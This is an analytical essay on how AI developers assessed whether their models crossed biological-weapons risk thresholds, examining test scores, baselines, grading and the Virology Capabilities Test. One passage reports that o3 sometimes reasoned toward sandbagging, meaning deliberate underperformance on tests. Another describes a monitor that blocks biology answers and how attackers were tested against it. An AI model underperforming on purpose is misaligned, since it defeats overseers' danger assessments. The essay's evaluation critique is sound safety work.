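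On the VCT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and both beat the human baseline. Anthropic wrote that within a year its models had gone from scoring below world-class virologists to "comfortably exceeding" them. But Anthropic's threshold for this test in February was expert-level performance in every subfield, and it did not report whether the model met it. By May, Anthropic had replaced that threshold with the experts' average score of 22.1%, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed, and declared the test saturated.

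The questions on biological weapons look like the clearest shortfall, with 17 against a bar of 27. Yet 17 out of 33 is just over half, and a model exactly as good as the experts would also beat them on about half the questions, ignoring ties. The probability of such a model reaching 27 by chance is

$$\frac{1}{2^{33}}\sum_{k=27}^{33}\binom{33}{k}\approx 0.00016,$$

or about 1.6 in 10,000. To have an even chance of reaching the bar, a model would have to beat the experts on about four questions in five. A score below 27 therefore shows that the model was not far better than the experts. It does not show that the model knew less than they did, and the result is what one would expect if it knew about as much.

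Anthropic also set the bar by counting questions on which the model "matches or exceeds" experts, but reported the number on which it exceeded them, so any ties would raise its score above 17. Anthropic later gave the score as 18 and warned that human grading made the test unreliable. The extra question doesn't change the verdict, but if graders can disagree about the total, small differences between models on this test mean little.

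A high bar would make sense for a test meant to confirm that a model has reached ASL-3, but it is much too lenient for ruling ASL-3 out. The exception would be if a novice with access to an expert's knowledge were still harmless, which may be true but can't be established with these questions.

On LabBench, Anthropic was stricter with itself than its own rule required. The threshold was human-level performance on all four tasks. Anthropic reported that the model beat human experts at planning cloning work, was approaching them at understanding protocols and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and was worse at interpreting scientific figures. Anthropic could have used the figures result to say the model was below the threshold, but it discounted the test as saturated. This was sensible, since someone planning an attack can interpret the figures themselves. The cloning result is also a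 marked change from o1-preview, which scored well below experts on a similar set of questions five months earlier.

By February 2025, two of the automated tests could no longer rule out much, the long-form tasks were inconclusive, and scores on the knowledge questions were consistent with expert-level knowledge. The verdict depended on the planning trial and on experts' opinions of the model's advice.

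### How much weight "critical failures" can carry

Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice at key steps, made fewer mistakes at critical ones and could work with a user for longer. It still argued for ASL-2 because the model made too many serious errors for anyone to succeed from beginning to end. No participant in the trials, with or without the model, wrote a convincing plan free of "critical failures". The Deloitte red-teamers also found errors that would have prevented success in the real world, though some saw notable improvements in the model's knowledge of certain steps. Anthropic added that some routes to a weapon require specialised skill or tacit knowledge that standard biology tests do not cover.

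This argument is sensible in principle. Making a weapon requires a chain of steps, and getting most of them right doesn't help if an essential one is wrong. It would also explain how someone could score 91% with a plan that fails, since the marking scheme gives credit for each part even when the plan as a whole has a critical failure.

But Anthropic did not publish the criteria for a critical failure, and the argument depends heavily on them. A plan may contain an error that makes success impossible and that the writer would never discover, or one that would show up at the first attempt, after which the writer could ask the model what went wrong. The participants had 12 hours and tried nothing out, so they had no chance to find errors of the second kind. Someone with months to spend would, and the model outscored experts at troubleshooting virology experiments in the VCT. If most of the failures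 were of the second kind, they are much weaker evidence about what a persistent person could do.

Every failed attempt uses up time, money and materials and increases the risk of discovery. A beginner may not be able to tell which step failed. Some red-teamers thought there were too many critical failures for an attack to succeed, which suggests that each plan contained several errors. Anthropic could have made this argument much stronger by publishing how many failures each plan contained and how many would have been easy to notice, without describing the failures themselves.

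The trial also had no expert group. If trained virologists with 12 hours and an internet connection would also have written plans with at least one critical failure, the finding would be weak evidence about either novices or the model. Grading even a few plans written by specialists would have shown whether a plan without critical failures was attainable under those conditions.

The small sample also limits what the result can show. If 20 people used the model and none wrote a plan free of critical failures, the true rate of such plans could still be as high as about 14%. A far lower rate would still be alarming across the large number of people the ASL-3 threshold covers.

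Several parts of the evidence also depend on Deloitte, which graded the plans, supplied the red-teamers, helped build the long-form virology tasks, helped collect the expert scores for the VCT and wrote the 33 knowledge questions. Using the same firm is understandable because specialists in this field are scarce. But if its staff were too strict or too lenient about what counts as a fatal mistake, the same bias would affect both the trial and the red-teaming, and the agreement between them would be less reassuring.

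Anthropic's later conduct suggests that critical failures alone were never enough to rule out ASL-3. In February 2025, they were the main argument for ruling it out for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May, Anthropic reported that everyone who used Claude Opus 4 in a repeat of the trial also had critical failures, yet it could not rule out ASL-3 for that model. The February verdict must therefore have relied heavily on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower uplift ratio, and it shares the weaknesses of that measure.

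The American and British government institutes tested the model before release, and Anthropic wrote that it drew on their analysis in deciding the safety level. It also consulted outside experts on the final results. These checks make a serious mistake less likely, but readers of the card cannot tell what the institutes found or whether any of the experts disagreed.

The published results support the judgement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not reliably guide a novice to a weapon. They support the claim that it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold much less strongly, because none of the tests measures that distance reliably.

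### The alarm before release and the warning after it

In May 2025, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that senior members of Anthropic's safety team had contacted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in mid-February, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. They were concerned that without the right safeguards people could use the model to help create biological weapons. Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

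Members of the Frontier Red Team, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, were at a security conference in California. They retested the model in a hotel room with biosecurity experts from Gryphon Scientific while Amodei joined by video. The team offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours. Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it a little later than planned. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

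The card is consistent with this account. Anthropic wrote that the first results had "revealed complex patterns in model capabilities" and that it had therefore added several rounds of argument between the Frontier Red Team and the team that criticises its reports. The delay is evidence that the process could hold up a release when doing so was expensive, and it shows that people who knew the model well did not find the ASL-3 decision obvious. Neither the card nor Bloomberg Businessweek explains which new results decided the question, so it is unclear whether the retesting produced better evidence or a more favourable reading of the existing evidence.

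In the same card, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. The warning is consistent with the verdict, since a new model can be much more capable than the last, but it shows that "sufficiently far away" meant a distance Anthropic thought a single release might cover. At the time, the blog post *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* praised the safety work as "world-class" and judged that the model looked safe, but predicted that Anthropic was about to enter "the danger zone".

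Before its next model came out, Anthropic sped up work on targeted classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests and answers, and on monitoring how people used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also pointed to its recent research on Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training on almost any subject.

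## Deep research and o3, February to April 2025: "on the cusp" of the High threshold

In February 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI published a system card for deep research, an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI rated it Medium for CBRN risk, the same rating as o1, but this time warned that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That ability would put them over the High threshold, which the company expected models to cross in the near future.

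Seven weeks later, OpenAI repeated the warning almost word for word in the card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Deep research ran on an early version of o3 optimised for browsing, so its card and the o3 card describe two stages of one model, mostly on the same tests. Scores rose between February and April, but the models remained below High.

### From Medium to "does not reach High"

OpenAI switched to Version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. Under the old version, its Safety Advisory Group had rated deep research Medium in all four categories (CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy). Under the new one, the group determined that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of three categories, including biological and chemical capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, lists nuclear and radiological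 risks among the areas that still need better threat models and tests. The April verdict on o3 and o4-mini therefore covers fewer dangers than the February verdict on deep research.

The old release rule applied to a model's risk after safeguards, so a model's refusals could count in its favour. Under the new rules (Version 2), OpenAI first assesses what the model is capable of. It has to write a Safeguards Report showing that its protections are good enough only if the model crosses the High threshold. The released model's refusals should make no difference to the capability assessment, so the results that matter most for o3 are those of the helpful-only versions.

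*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that the Low and Medium levels, which version 2 removed, were useful because they helped people compare models on a rough scale from no danger to critical danger. It concedes that OpenAI could release Medium models anyway, and that any good model would by then have been at least Medium. Version 2 has no official way to distinguish a model just below High from one well below it. The o3 card uses the phrase "on the cusp" informally for this purpose.

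### What deep research scored

OpenAI reported six biology tests for deep research. The table gives the best result for any version of the agent.

| Test | Best result | Human baseline | Gain from browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a threat | Above 20% in every category | None given | Not reported |
| SecureBio virology questions | 62% | Average 40% | Some, no figure given |
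| BioLP-bench | Highest of the models compared | Experts 38.4% | 2 points |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 28% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 1 point |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | 72% | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | 4 points |
| WMDP biology | 90% | None given | 3 points |

The last test is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. o1 and o3-mini had already scored 86% on its 1,520 biology questions, so it was of little use for telling models apart.

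On the long-form questions, the version without safety training scored above 20% in every category without browsing, while the released version refused and scored zero on all the physical stages. OpenAI wrote that the test was reaching saturation, which is surprising because the scores may have been only a little above 20%. The same figure appears in the cards for o3-mini and o3, so it may be an internal cut-off below which OpenAI treats the test as reassuring, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

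Deep research's clearest shortfall was on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, where it got about 30 of the 108 questions right and the median scientist got about 45. Oddly, the two released versions, with and without browsing, scored higher than the versions without safety training, which OpenAI tests to find the "worst known case". Either the difference is noise or OpenAI had not brought out the full ability of the versions without safety training on this test.

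In February, the High threshold still covered experts who develop novel threats. Biosecurity specialists from the company Signature Science also questioned deep research to test it against this part of the threshold. They found it a step beyond o1 because it could connect knowledge from separate sources and apply it in new ways. However, none of its answers was both novel and technically feasible, and none of the 31 scenarios they analysed reached a High or Critical level. This is fairly direct evidence that the model fell short of that part of the threshold.

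There was much less evidence about novices. OpenAI consulted a different set of experts, who had access to the model with and without its safety training. They thought "the average novice would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat.

This is the only outside opinion about novices in either card, and it sets a higher bar than the threshold does. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in fifty would help a great deal without coming close to fully enabling the novice. An average also leaves out the most capable novices, as it did in Anthropic's planning trial. The experts based their opinion on limited use of the model and on the test results that OpenAI showed them, so it is partly an interpretation of the same scores.

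### o3 against each baseline

The April card reports four biology tests and no longer includes BioLP-bench, WMDP or the experts' questioning. There are good reasons to omit them. Both benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers, and Version 2 had moved novel threats from High to Critical. But BioLP-bench was the open-ended troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's recent models beat the experts. Without it, the only such test left was ProtocolQA, on which OpenAI's models had always trailed the experts.

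| Test | Result in the o3 card | Baselines beaten | Baselines not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Helpful-only o3 and o4-mini above 20% in every category, "reaching saturation" | None given | None given |
| SecureBio virology questions | All models above the human average, including GPT-4o | Average 40% | None given |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Helpful-only o3 with browsing above the median, all other versions below it | Median 42%, by one version | Consensus 54% |
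| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | All o3 and o4-mini versions between the two baselines | 80th percentile 63% | Consensus 80% |

With browsing, the helpful-only o3 scored above every single-expert baseline in the table and below every baseline based on experts' pooled answers. One could therefore accurately say that this version outperforms experts at virology troubleshooting, repairing protocols and tacit knowledge, or that it falls short of experts at the last two, if "experts" in the second claim means a consensus.

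Beating the average virologist was never a sign that a model was High. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, did it by about one point, or three or four questions out of 350. o3 also outscored virologists on the public version of the test, which SecureBio released the same month, but that doesn't make the 40% line more useful for deciding a threshold.

The ProtocolQA result is more important. In January, o3-mini's score of 23% had been the best evidence in OpenAI's cards that its models could not guide someone through laboratory problems. Deep research reached 28%, and a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing then passed the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI mentions this only as an exception in a sentence about models falling short. Yet of the models in the card, this version is the closest to what a user would have after getting around o3's safety training.

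The median and the consensus are hard to tell apart with so few questions. If the 108 questions are a sample of the problems that come up in laboratories, any score between 42% and 54% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, which always takes in at least one of the two baselines. OpenAI's published confidence intervals omit this source of error because they measure only how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same questions again, and the company acknowledges that they can be too narrow. The same calculation for deep research gives a range of about 20% to 37%, which is below the median scientist. OpenAI could therefore say with some confidence in February that its model was worse than a typical scientist on this test, but it could no longer say so in April.

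### How the published cards have changed

OpenAI has since republished both cards as web pages. On the o3 page, the biology section has the same wording and verdict as the April 2025 PDF. OpenAI updated the results of a software engineering test in July 2025, and in April 2026 it added a section on the model's written reasoning, which moved biology from section 4.2 to section 5.2. According to a banner on the page, the model is no longer in production. The page is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before o3 came out.

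The web page for deep research differs from its PDF much more. OpenAI kept the Medium rating, the warning, the list of six tests and the charts. It removed the written results for each test, the findings from Signature Science and the experts' opinion about novices, which was the only outside judgement on that subject that supported the rating. A table near the beginning, which originally matched risks with safeguards, now shows the thresholds from Version 2, which OpenAI adopted seven weeks after the card's date. Those thresholds do not include the Medium level that the page still assigns to deep research.

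### Browsing and contamination

Both models can search the web, which makes their scores harder to interpret. A test is contaminated when the model may have found the answers somewhere instead of working them out. The main precaution used to be keeping the questions out of the training data, but a model that can browse can still find the answers online during the test.

The deep research card's hacking results show how much finding answers online can raise a score. OpenAI used public puzzles in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Deep research often found solutions that other people had posted. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level puzzles and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. With them removed, browsing made no measurable difference.

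OpenAI reported no such filtering for biology. It compared scores with and without browsing, reasoning that leaked answers would produce a large gain. Browsing raised scores by one to three points on the three tests based on published questions, and by four points on the unpublished tacit-knowledge set. If the agent had been finding answer keys, one would expect larger gains on the published questions, so the comparison gives some reassurance about deep research. But it can't detect answers that a model memorised during training, because these would raise scores equally with and without browsing.

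The reassurance about contamination is weaker for o3. In February, OpenAI argued that contamination had little effect on ProtocolQA scores because browsing barely changed them. In April, browsing may have lifted o3 above the median, since every version without browsing scored below it. OpenAI did not repeat its argument and noted only that some risk of contamination remained. The score with browsing is the strongest evidence against the below-High verdict, but possible contamination also makes it one of the easiest results to dispute.

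Looking things up can be legitimate, though, because a person who wants help with an experiment doesn't care whether the model found the answer or worked it out. If o3 found the correct version of a protocol and compared it with the faulty one, the score reflects real help, because o3 would do the same for a user. But if it found an online discussion of the test question, the score doesn't show how well it would handle a new problem. On the virology questions, which are also unpublished, OpenAI concluded that deep research benefited from finding useful information and had no access to the answers.

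Even real help of this kind might not count as uplift, because the High threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Those included search engines, which a novice could have used to find some of the same pages. An uplift trial with novices would have measured the difference, but OpenAI published none for deep research or o3.

### Why the scores are a lower bound

In both cards, as in Version 2, OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on a model's ability, because later prompts, training or tools could reveal more. A high enough score can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold. To conclude that a model is below the threshold, the evaluator also needs an estimate of how far its true ability could exceed its score, and neither card gives one for biology.

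The o3 card also mentions that scores could be too low because a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes reasoned in this way in tests built to look for it, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would reward doing so. METR, a nonprofit that tested how well o3 works on its own, saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs but warned that it might not be visible there. Neither organisation was testing biology, and there is no evidence that o3 held back on the biology questions. In Version 2, OpenAI proposes responding to sandbagging by either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Such a limit would have been useful for a model so close to the threshold, even without sandbagging.

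### How the Safety Advisory Group decides

The deep research card describes how OpenAI turns test scores into a risk rating. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which runs the tests, uses "indicators" to link results to possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the indicators and the levels they imply. If a result meets an indicator's threshold, or appears to be approaching it, the group analyses the data further before deciding, so a high score alone does not settle the rating.

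For cybersecurity, the card reports that deep research met the indicator for Medium on the hacking puzzles but fell short of the one for High, even when OpenAI included attempts in which the model had found solutions online. For biology, OpenAI didn't publish what score would indicate High on any of the six tests, or whether deep research had reached such a score. The company did write that the model was close to the threshold, so it had presumably met or approached at least one indicator. The group should then have done its further analysis, but neither card describes that analysis for biology.

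Under Version 2, a committee of the board oversees the leadership's final decision, but the framework doesn't supply the missing scores.

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out which result on its biology tests would have changed the verdict, or whether any result would have. Anthropic published some numerical pass marks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so readers could see that one was badly placed, because it was too high for any result in the company's planning trial to reach. There is still a case for leaving the decision to judgement, since a bad pass mark can be worse than none and a group that weighs all the evidence can allow for contamination and saturated tests.

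The group may have had other evidence. OpenAI gave the American and British government AI institutes early access to o3 and o4-mini for biological testing. The card summarises what three private organisations found on autonomy, deception and hacking, but gives no results from the institutes.

### What separates "on the cusp" from "over"

The consensus baseline could be the dividing line, since no version of o3 reached it on either test that has one. But OpenAI never argued that a novice would need a whole team's help, and the helpful-only o3 outscored the typical scientist on every test with a typical-scientist baseline.

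Laboratory skill is another possible reason for the below-threshold verdict. OpenAI had earlier stated that its models cannot replace this skill, but its summaries of the biology results for deep research and o3 omit that statement. They keep the statement that the models help experts plan, followed by the warning about novices. OpenAI may still have believed that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, but it no longer gave this as a reason. Neither card reports an experiment in which anyone used the models in a laboratory.

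The closest thing to a direct answer is the experts' opinion that an average novice would not be fully enabled. That opinion was about deep research in February. The o3 card neither repeats nor updates it, although the score on the most relevant troubleshooting test had risen by at least 14 points by then.

None of this shows that o3 was over the threshold. Its multiple-choice results were hardly different from those of earlier models, ProtocolQA is only one test, and novices would still have had to obtain materials and do the work. The published evidence fits a model just below the threshold or just above it about equally well. It supports "on the cusp" better than "does not reach High", because only the first phrase allows for uncertainty. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the companies' evaluations, objected that OpenAI had not explained how its results led to its verdict.

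Anthropic's policy requires a model to be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so a model that its developer described as on the cusp would probably have needed the stronger safeguards. Though not required to, OpenAI added a monitor before releasing o3, a reasoning model that can block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get such answers, and in a simulation the monitor caught 305 of the 309 unsafe conversations they flagged (98.7%). The simulation didn't include attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those.

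This makes the verdict less consequential than it would have been for a model with no such protection. A High classification would still have required OpenAI to show in a Safeguards Report that its protections were sufficient, and to meet a higher security standard. Three months later, OpenAI began treating a new agent as High as a precaution.

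## The public virology test of April 2025 and what beating experts on it means

In the week after OpenAI released o3, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with scores for virologists and leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already used SecureBio's virology questions in their system cards, but neither had explained in much detail where the questions or the human scores came from. The paper, by Jasper Götting and colleagues, explained both and reported that o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities. Neither company treated this kind of result as enough to put a model over its threshold.

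### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio wanted to measure the help a researcher gets from an experienced colleague when an experiment goes wrong. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, each question on the test describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the model or person has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover virology methods that could be used for medicine or misused, along with closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

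By SecureBio's count, 68 virologists wrote a total of more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Each had done at least one year of graduate-level research, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

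The web-search check matters because a correct answer that a non-expert could not have found online is better evidence of uplift than one copied from a textbook. A later trial suggests that the check worked. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices who had up to 90 minutes per question and internet access, but no language models, scored only 5.1%. However, removing the easy questions means that the VCT covers the problems on which virologists most need advice, so a score on it is weak evidence of how a model compares with them on routine work.

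For the human baseline, virologists named their areas of expertise and answered questions chosen to match. According to Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at SecureBio, the experts who took a group of SecureBio tests that includes the VCT had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues is a significant handicap, since SecureBio describes asking several of them as the normal way to solve such a problem.

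### What the virologists and the models scored

The virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions in their own fields. The table gives each model's score on the whole test and the share of virologists it outscored.

| Model | Score on the whole test | Virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |

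The last column is the fairer comparison because it scores each model against each virologist on the same questions, the ones that virologist answered. But it doesn't show how much a model beat each expert by, and a virologist who answered few questions may have been lucky or unlucky. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 before its release, found that it was the second model to outscore every expert, after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

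The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, 14 months before the paper and before any of the reasoning models whose system cards later discussed virology. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the paper, and Laura Hiscott report in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) that o1 beat 89% of the experts. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low for biological risk, beat 53%.

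The specialists did badly because each correct answer represents an agreement among a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse at identifying that agreement than it had expected. The leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio thinks this is because they have absorbed advice from many specialists, scattered across papers, online forums and patents, and can combine it as a group of colleagues would.

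The 22.1% expert baseline is an average of individual scores. The answer key is closer to a consensus baseline, because the people who wrote and reviewed a question should get nearly full marks on it. o3 scored about twice as high as the average specialist working alone, but far below what a group containing the right specialists could achieve.

Errors in the answer key could also explain the low scores. SecureBio found that models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers in a few cases, and it began to consider how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. But such errors would lower everyone's score, and they don't easily explain why o3's answers matched the key twice as often as the virologists' did.

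### Why the two formats give different numbers

In the VCT's main multiple-choice format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an open-weight model tested on a later version of the VCT, gives the scoring rule as

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{S}_i=S_i\right],$$

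where $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of true statements in question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model chose. The term in the sum is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so there is no credit for an answer that is almost right.

OpenAI used 350 of SecureBio's questions in a single-choice format, and people averaged 40%. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the VCT is an updated version of that set, so the questions are similar but not identical. Most of the difference between that 40% and the 22.1% on the VCT probably comes from the format.

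An invented question about baking shows how this happens. A loaf has come out flat and dense, and there are five possible explanations:

- The yeast was too old.
- The water was hot enough to kill the yeast.
- The dough had too little time to rise.
- The baker used white flour instead of wholemeal.
- The baker let the loaf cool before slicing it.

The first three are true and the last two are false. Someone who knows about yeast but not about rising times might select only the first two, and would get no marks, the same as someone who knows nothing about bread. In a single-choice version, with old yeast as the only true explanation among the five, the same person would get full marks. A random guess would also be right one time in five in that version, compared with about one time in 32 when each of the five statements has to be judged true or false.

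On the VCT, o3's 43.8% was about twice the experts' 22.1% in the same format, and o1's 59% on the single-choice questions was about one and a half times the 40% human average in OpenAI's card. Comparing scores across formats is misleading. Comparing o3's 43.8% with the 40% would make o3 look barely better than a virologist, while comparing o1's 59% with the 22.1% would make o1 look more than two and a half times as good as the experts.

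The stricter format also makes small differences in knowledge look large. Suppose every question has seven statements, the middle of the range, and each judgement is independent. Someone who judges 81% of the statements correctly would get all seven right about 22% of the time, like the average virologist. Someone who judges 89% correctly would score about 44%, like o3. On these assumptions, cutting the error rate from 19% to 11% doubles the score. The estimate is rough because mistakes tend to cluster in the hardest questions, but "twice as good as experts" describes o3's score more accurately than its knowledge.

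Both formats still give the model a list of possible answers. In 2025, OpenAI built an open-ended test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 unpublished protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. Each protocol has three questions about a mistake in carrying it out. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that o3 did best of the models tested but stayed below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score of 12 scientists with doctorates. A model could score below that and still beat most of the scientists, so the result does not show that o3 failed to match experts, but it does suggest that o3's lead over virologists depended partly on having answers to choose from.

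By 2026, that explanation had become less convincing. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on SecureBio's World Class Bio test, which requires written answers to very advanced questions. That put it ahead of every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### How models did on other biology tests

A month after the VCT appeared, Lennart Justen, one of its authors, published a broader comparison, *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025). Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of biology questions, running each model ten times on each set. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run can make one model look better than another by chance.

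The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists. Several models also matched or exceeded experts on Cloning Scenarios, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and the biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The cloning result is the most informative for the earlier verdicts, because o1-preview had clearly done worse than people on that test in September 2024.

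On three other measures, including the WMDP biology questions, scores levelled off well below 100%. Justen took this as a sign that models had saturated the tests and that some of the questions or answers were wrong. If a developer's threshold for concern is a score near 100% on such a test, its models might never reach it.

Models had not outscored experts on every benchmark. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, compared with 79% for experts, and that o4-mini scored 34% on BioLP-bench, compared with 38%. The ProtocolQA gap is about one question. The BioLP-bench gap is hardly more meaningful, since OpenAI had reported that the older o3-mini reached the expert score on that test, and a change in prompts or tools could account for a few points.

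Justen also found that, contrary to his expectations, asking a model to reason step by step made little difference compared with simply asking the question. One plausible reason is that many of these questions depend on an obscure practical fact, which a model can't work out if it never learned it. Letting o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for longer with their built-in reasoning features usually did improve their answers.

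### Could a novice use the answers?

The VCT did not test novices. SecureBio anticipated the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise, and partly accepted it. But it argued that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without an experienced guide.

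This is a reasonable account of how a novice might benefit, but it assumes they would know when to trust the model's advice. o3 scored 43.8%, so it got most of the questions wrong. Because the scoring was strict, many of the wrong answers may have contained only one mistake, such as a missing cause or one piece of bad advice among several good ones. An experienced virologist might notice the bad advice and ignore it, but a novice has less to check it against, and a model can word good and bad advice with equal confidence.

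A beginner could catch some mistakes by checking whether several models agree, or by trying the advice and seeing whether the experiment works, though this would take time and materials. But Zhang and colleagues found that when novices using models said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time across all the study's tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which access to models did not make novices more likely to complete the core tasks.

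The VCT score is a poor estimate of the chance of solving a real problem, though. If a project ran into five problems and o3's advice had a 43.8% chance of solving each, it would get someone through all five less than 2% of the time. By the same calculation, the average virologist would succeed about once in 1,900 tries. Virologists plainly finish projects more often than that, because they have weeks instead of half an hour, ask colleagues, and can try a second explanation when the first one fails. A novice with a model could do some of this too.

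The virologists' low scores therefore make the test weaker evidence both that a model is dangerous and that it is safe. People who can do the laboratory work average 22.1%, so someone can be dangerous without a high score, and a company that sets its threshold far above the experts' scores could judge a dangerous model safe. AI Frontiers similarly argues that company thresholds are becoming so demanding that real virologists might count as "not concerning enough". But virologists also have hands-on training, a laboratory and the experience to recognise a failed culture. A model that scores 43.8% gives its user none of these, so a novice using it may not be able to cause the harm that an expert could.

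### The case for restricting access

The VCT paper argues that expert-level help with highly dual-use methods "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology". According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, the paper proposes that developers keep such abilities out of public systems and use know-your-customer checks to give access to researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures. SecureBio describes a narrower restriction, under which public models would withhold expert guidance only on the methods most useful for causing mass harm.

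Hendrycks and Hiscott estimate that a few hundred virologists come from the top programmes, and that few if any of them want to cause a pandemic. They argue that if hundreds of millions of people had the same skills, the probability of a deliberate release would rise by orders of magnitude. Their argument is weakest in assuming that a model gives its users a virologist's skills, because the VCT measures only the quality of the model's answers. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that no freely available model could create and release a virus for a user with no expertise.

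However, the proposal doesn't depend on such a large increase. Default filters could be worthwhile even if a model helped only a few people who already had some training, provided the filters didn't hinder legitimate researchers much. The proposal also doesn't require a model to have crossed the High or ASL-3 threshold. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that safeguards can take months to build, so a company that waits for a test to prove the danger before starting will leave the model available in the meantime. The 14 months between the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the publication of its VCT result support this point.

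The burden on researchers is harder to judge. Every technique in the VCT is a standard method used for beneficial work, so a filter that blocked everything in the test would block a great deal of ordinary virology. SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model that matched their performance on problems like these would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, but none were using language models in their work at the time. Restrictions in early 2025 would therefore have disrupted little of this small group's research, but they could have hindered scientists much more as they started using the models.

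The Center for AI Safety reported that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, soon added safeguards as a result of the paper.

Vetting users works only while the developer controls access to the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. SecureBio released a second version of the VCT, with 279 questions, in July 2026. Reflection AI tested open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions and found that the best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

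## Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025: one card, two verdicts

In May 2025, a month after SecureBio published the VCT, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reached different verdicts on them in the same system card. It could not rule out that Opus 4, the more capable model, had reached the ASL-3 threshold, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It judged Sonnet 4 to be below that threshold and released it under ASL-2, as it had every earlier model. It judged both models to be below ASL-4, the next threshold, which concerns help for state weapons programmes.

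Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and called its decision "precautionary" and "provisional". The model therefore does not belong on a list of those that matched biology experts but stayed below their developers' thresholds. In its announcement, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic revised the card in July and September 2025, but the changes it listed concerned a footnote, formatting and a coding test, and the biology verdicts stayed the same.

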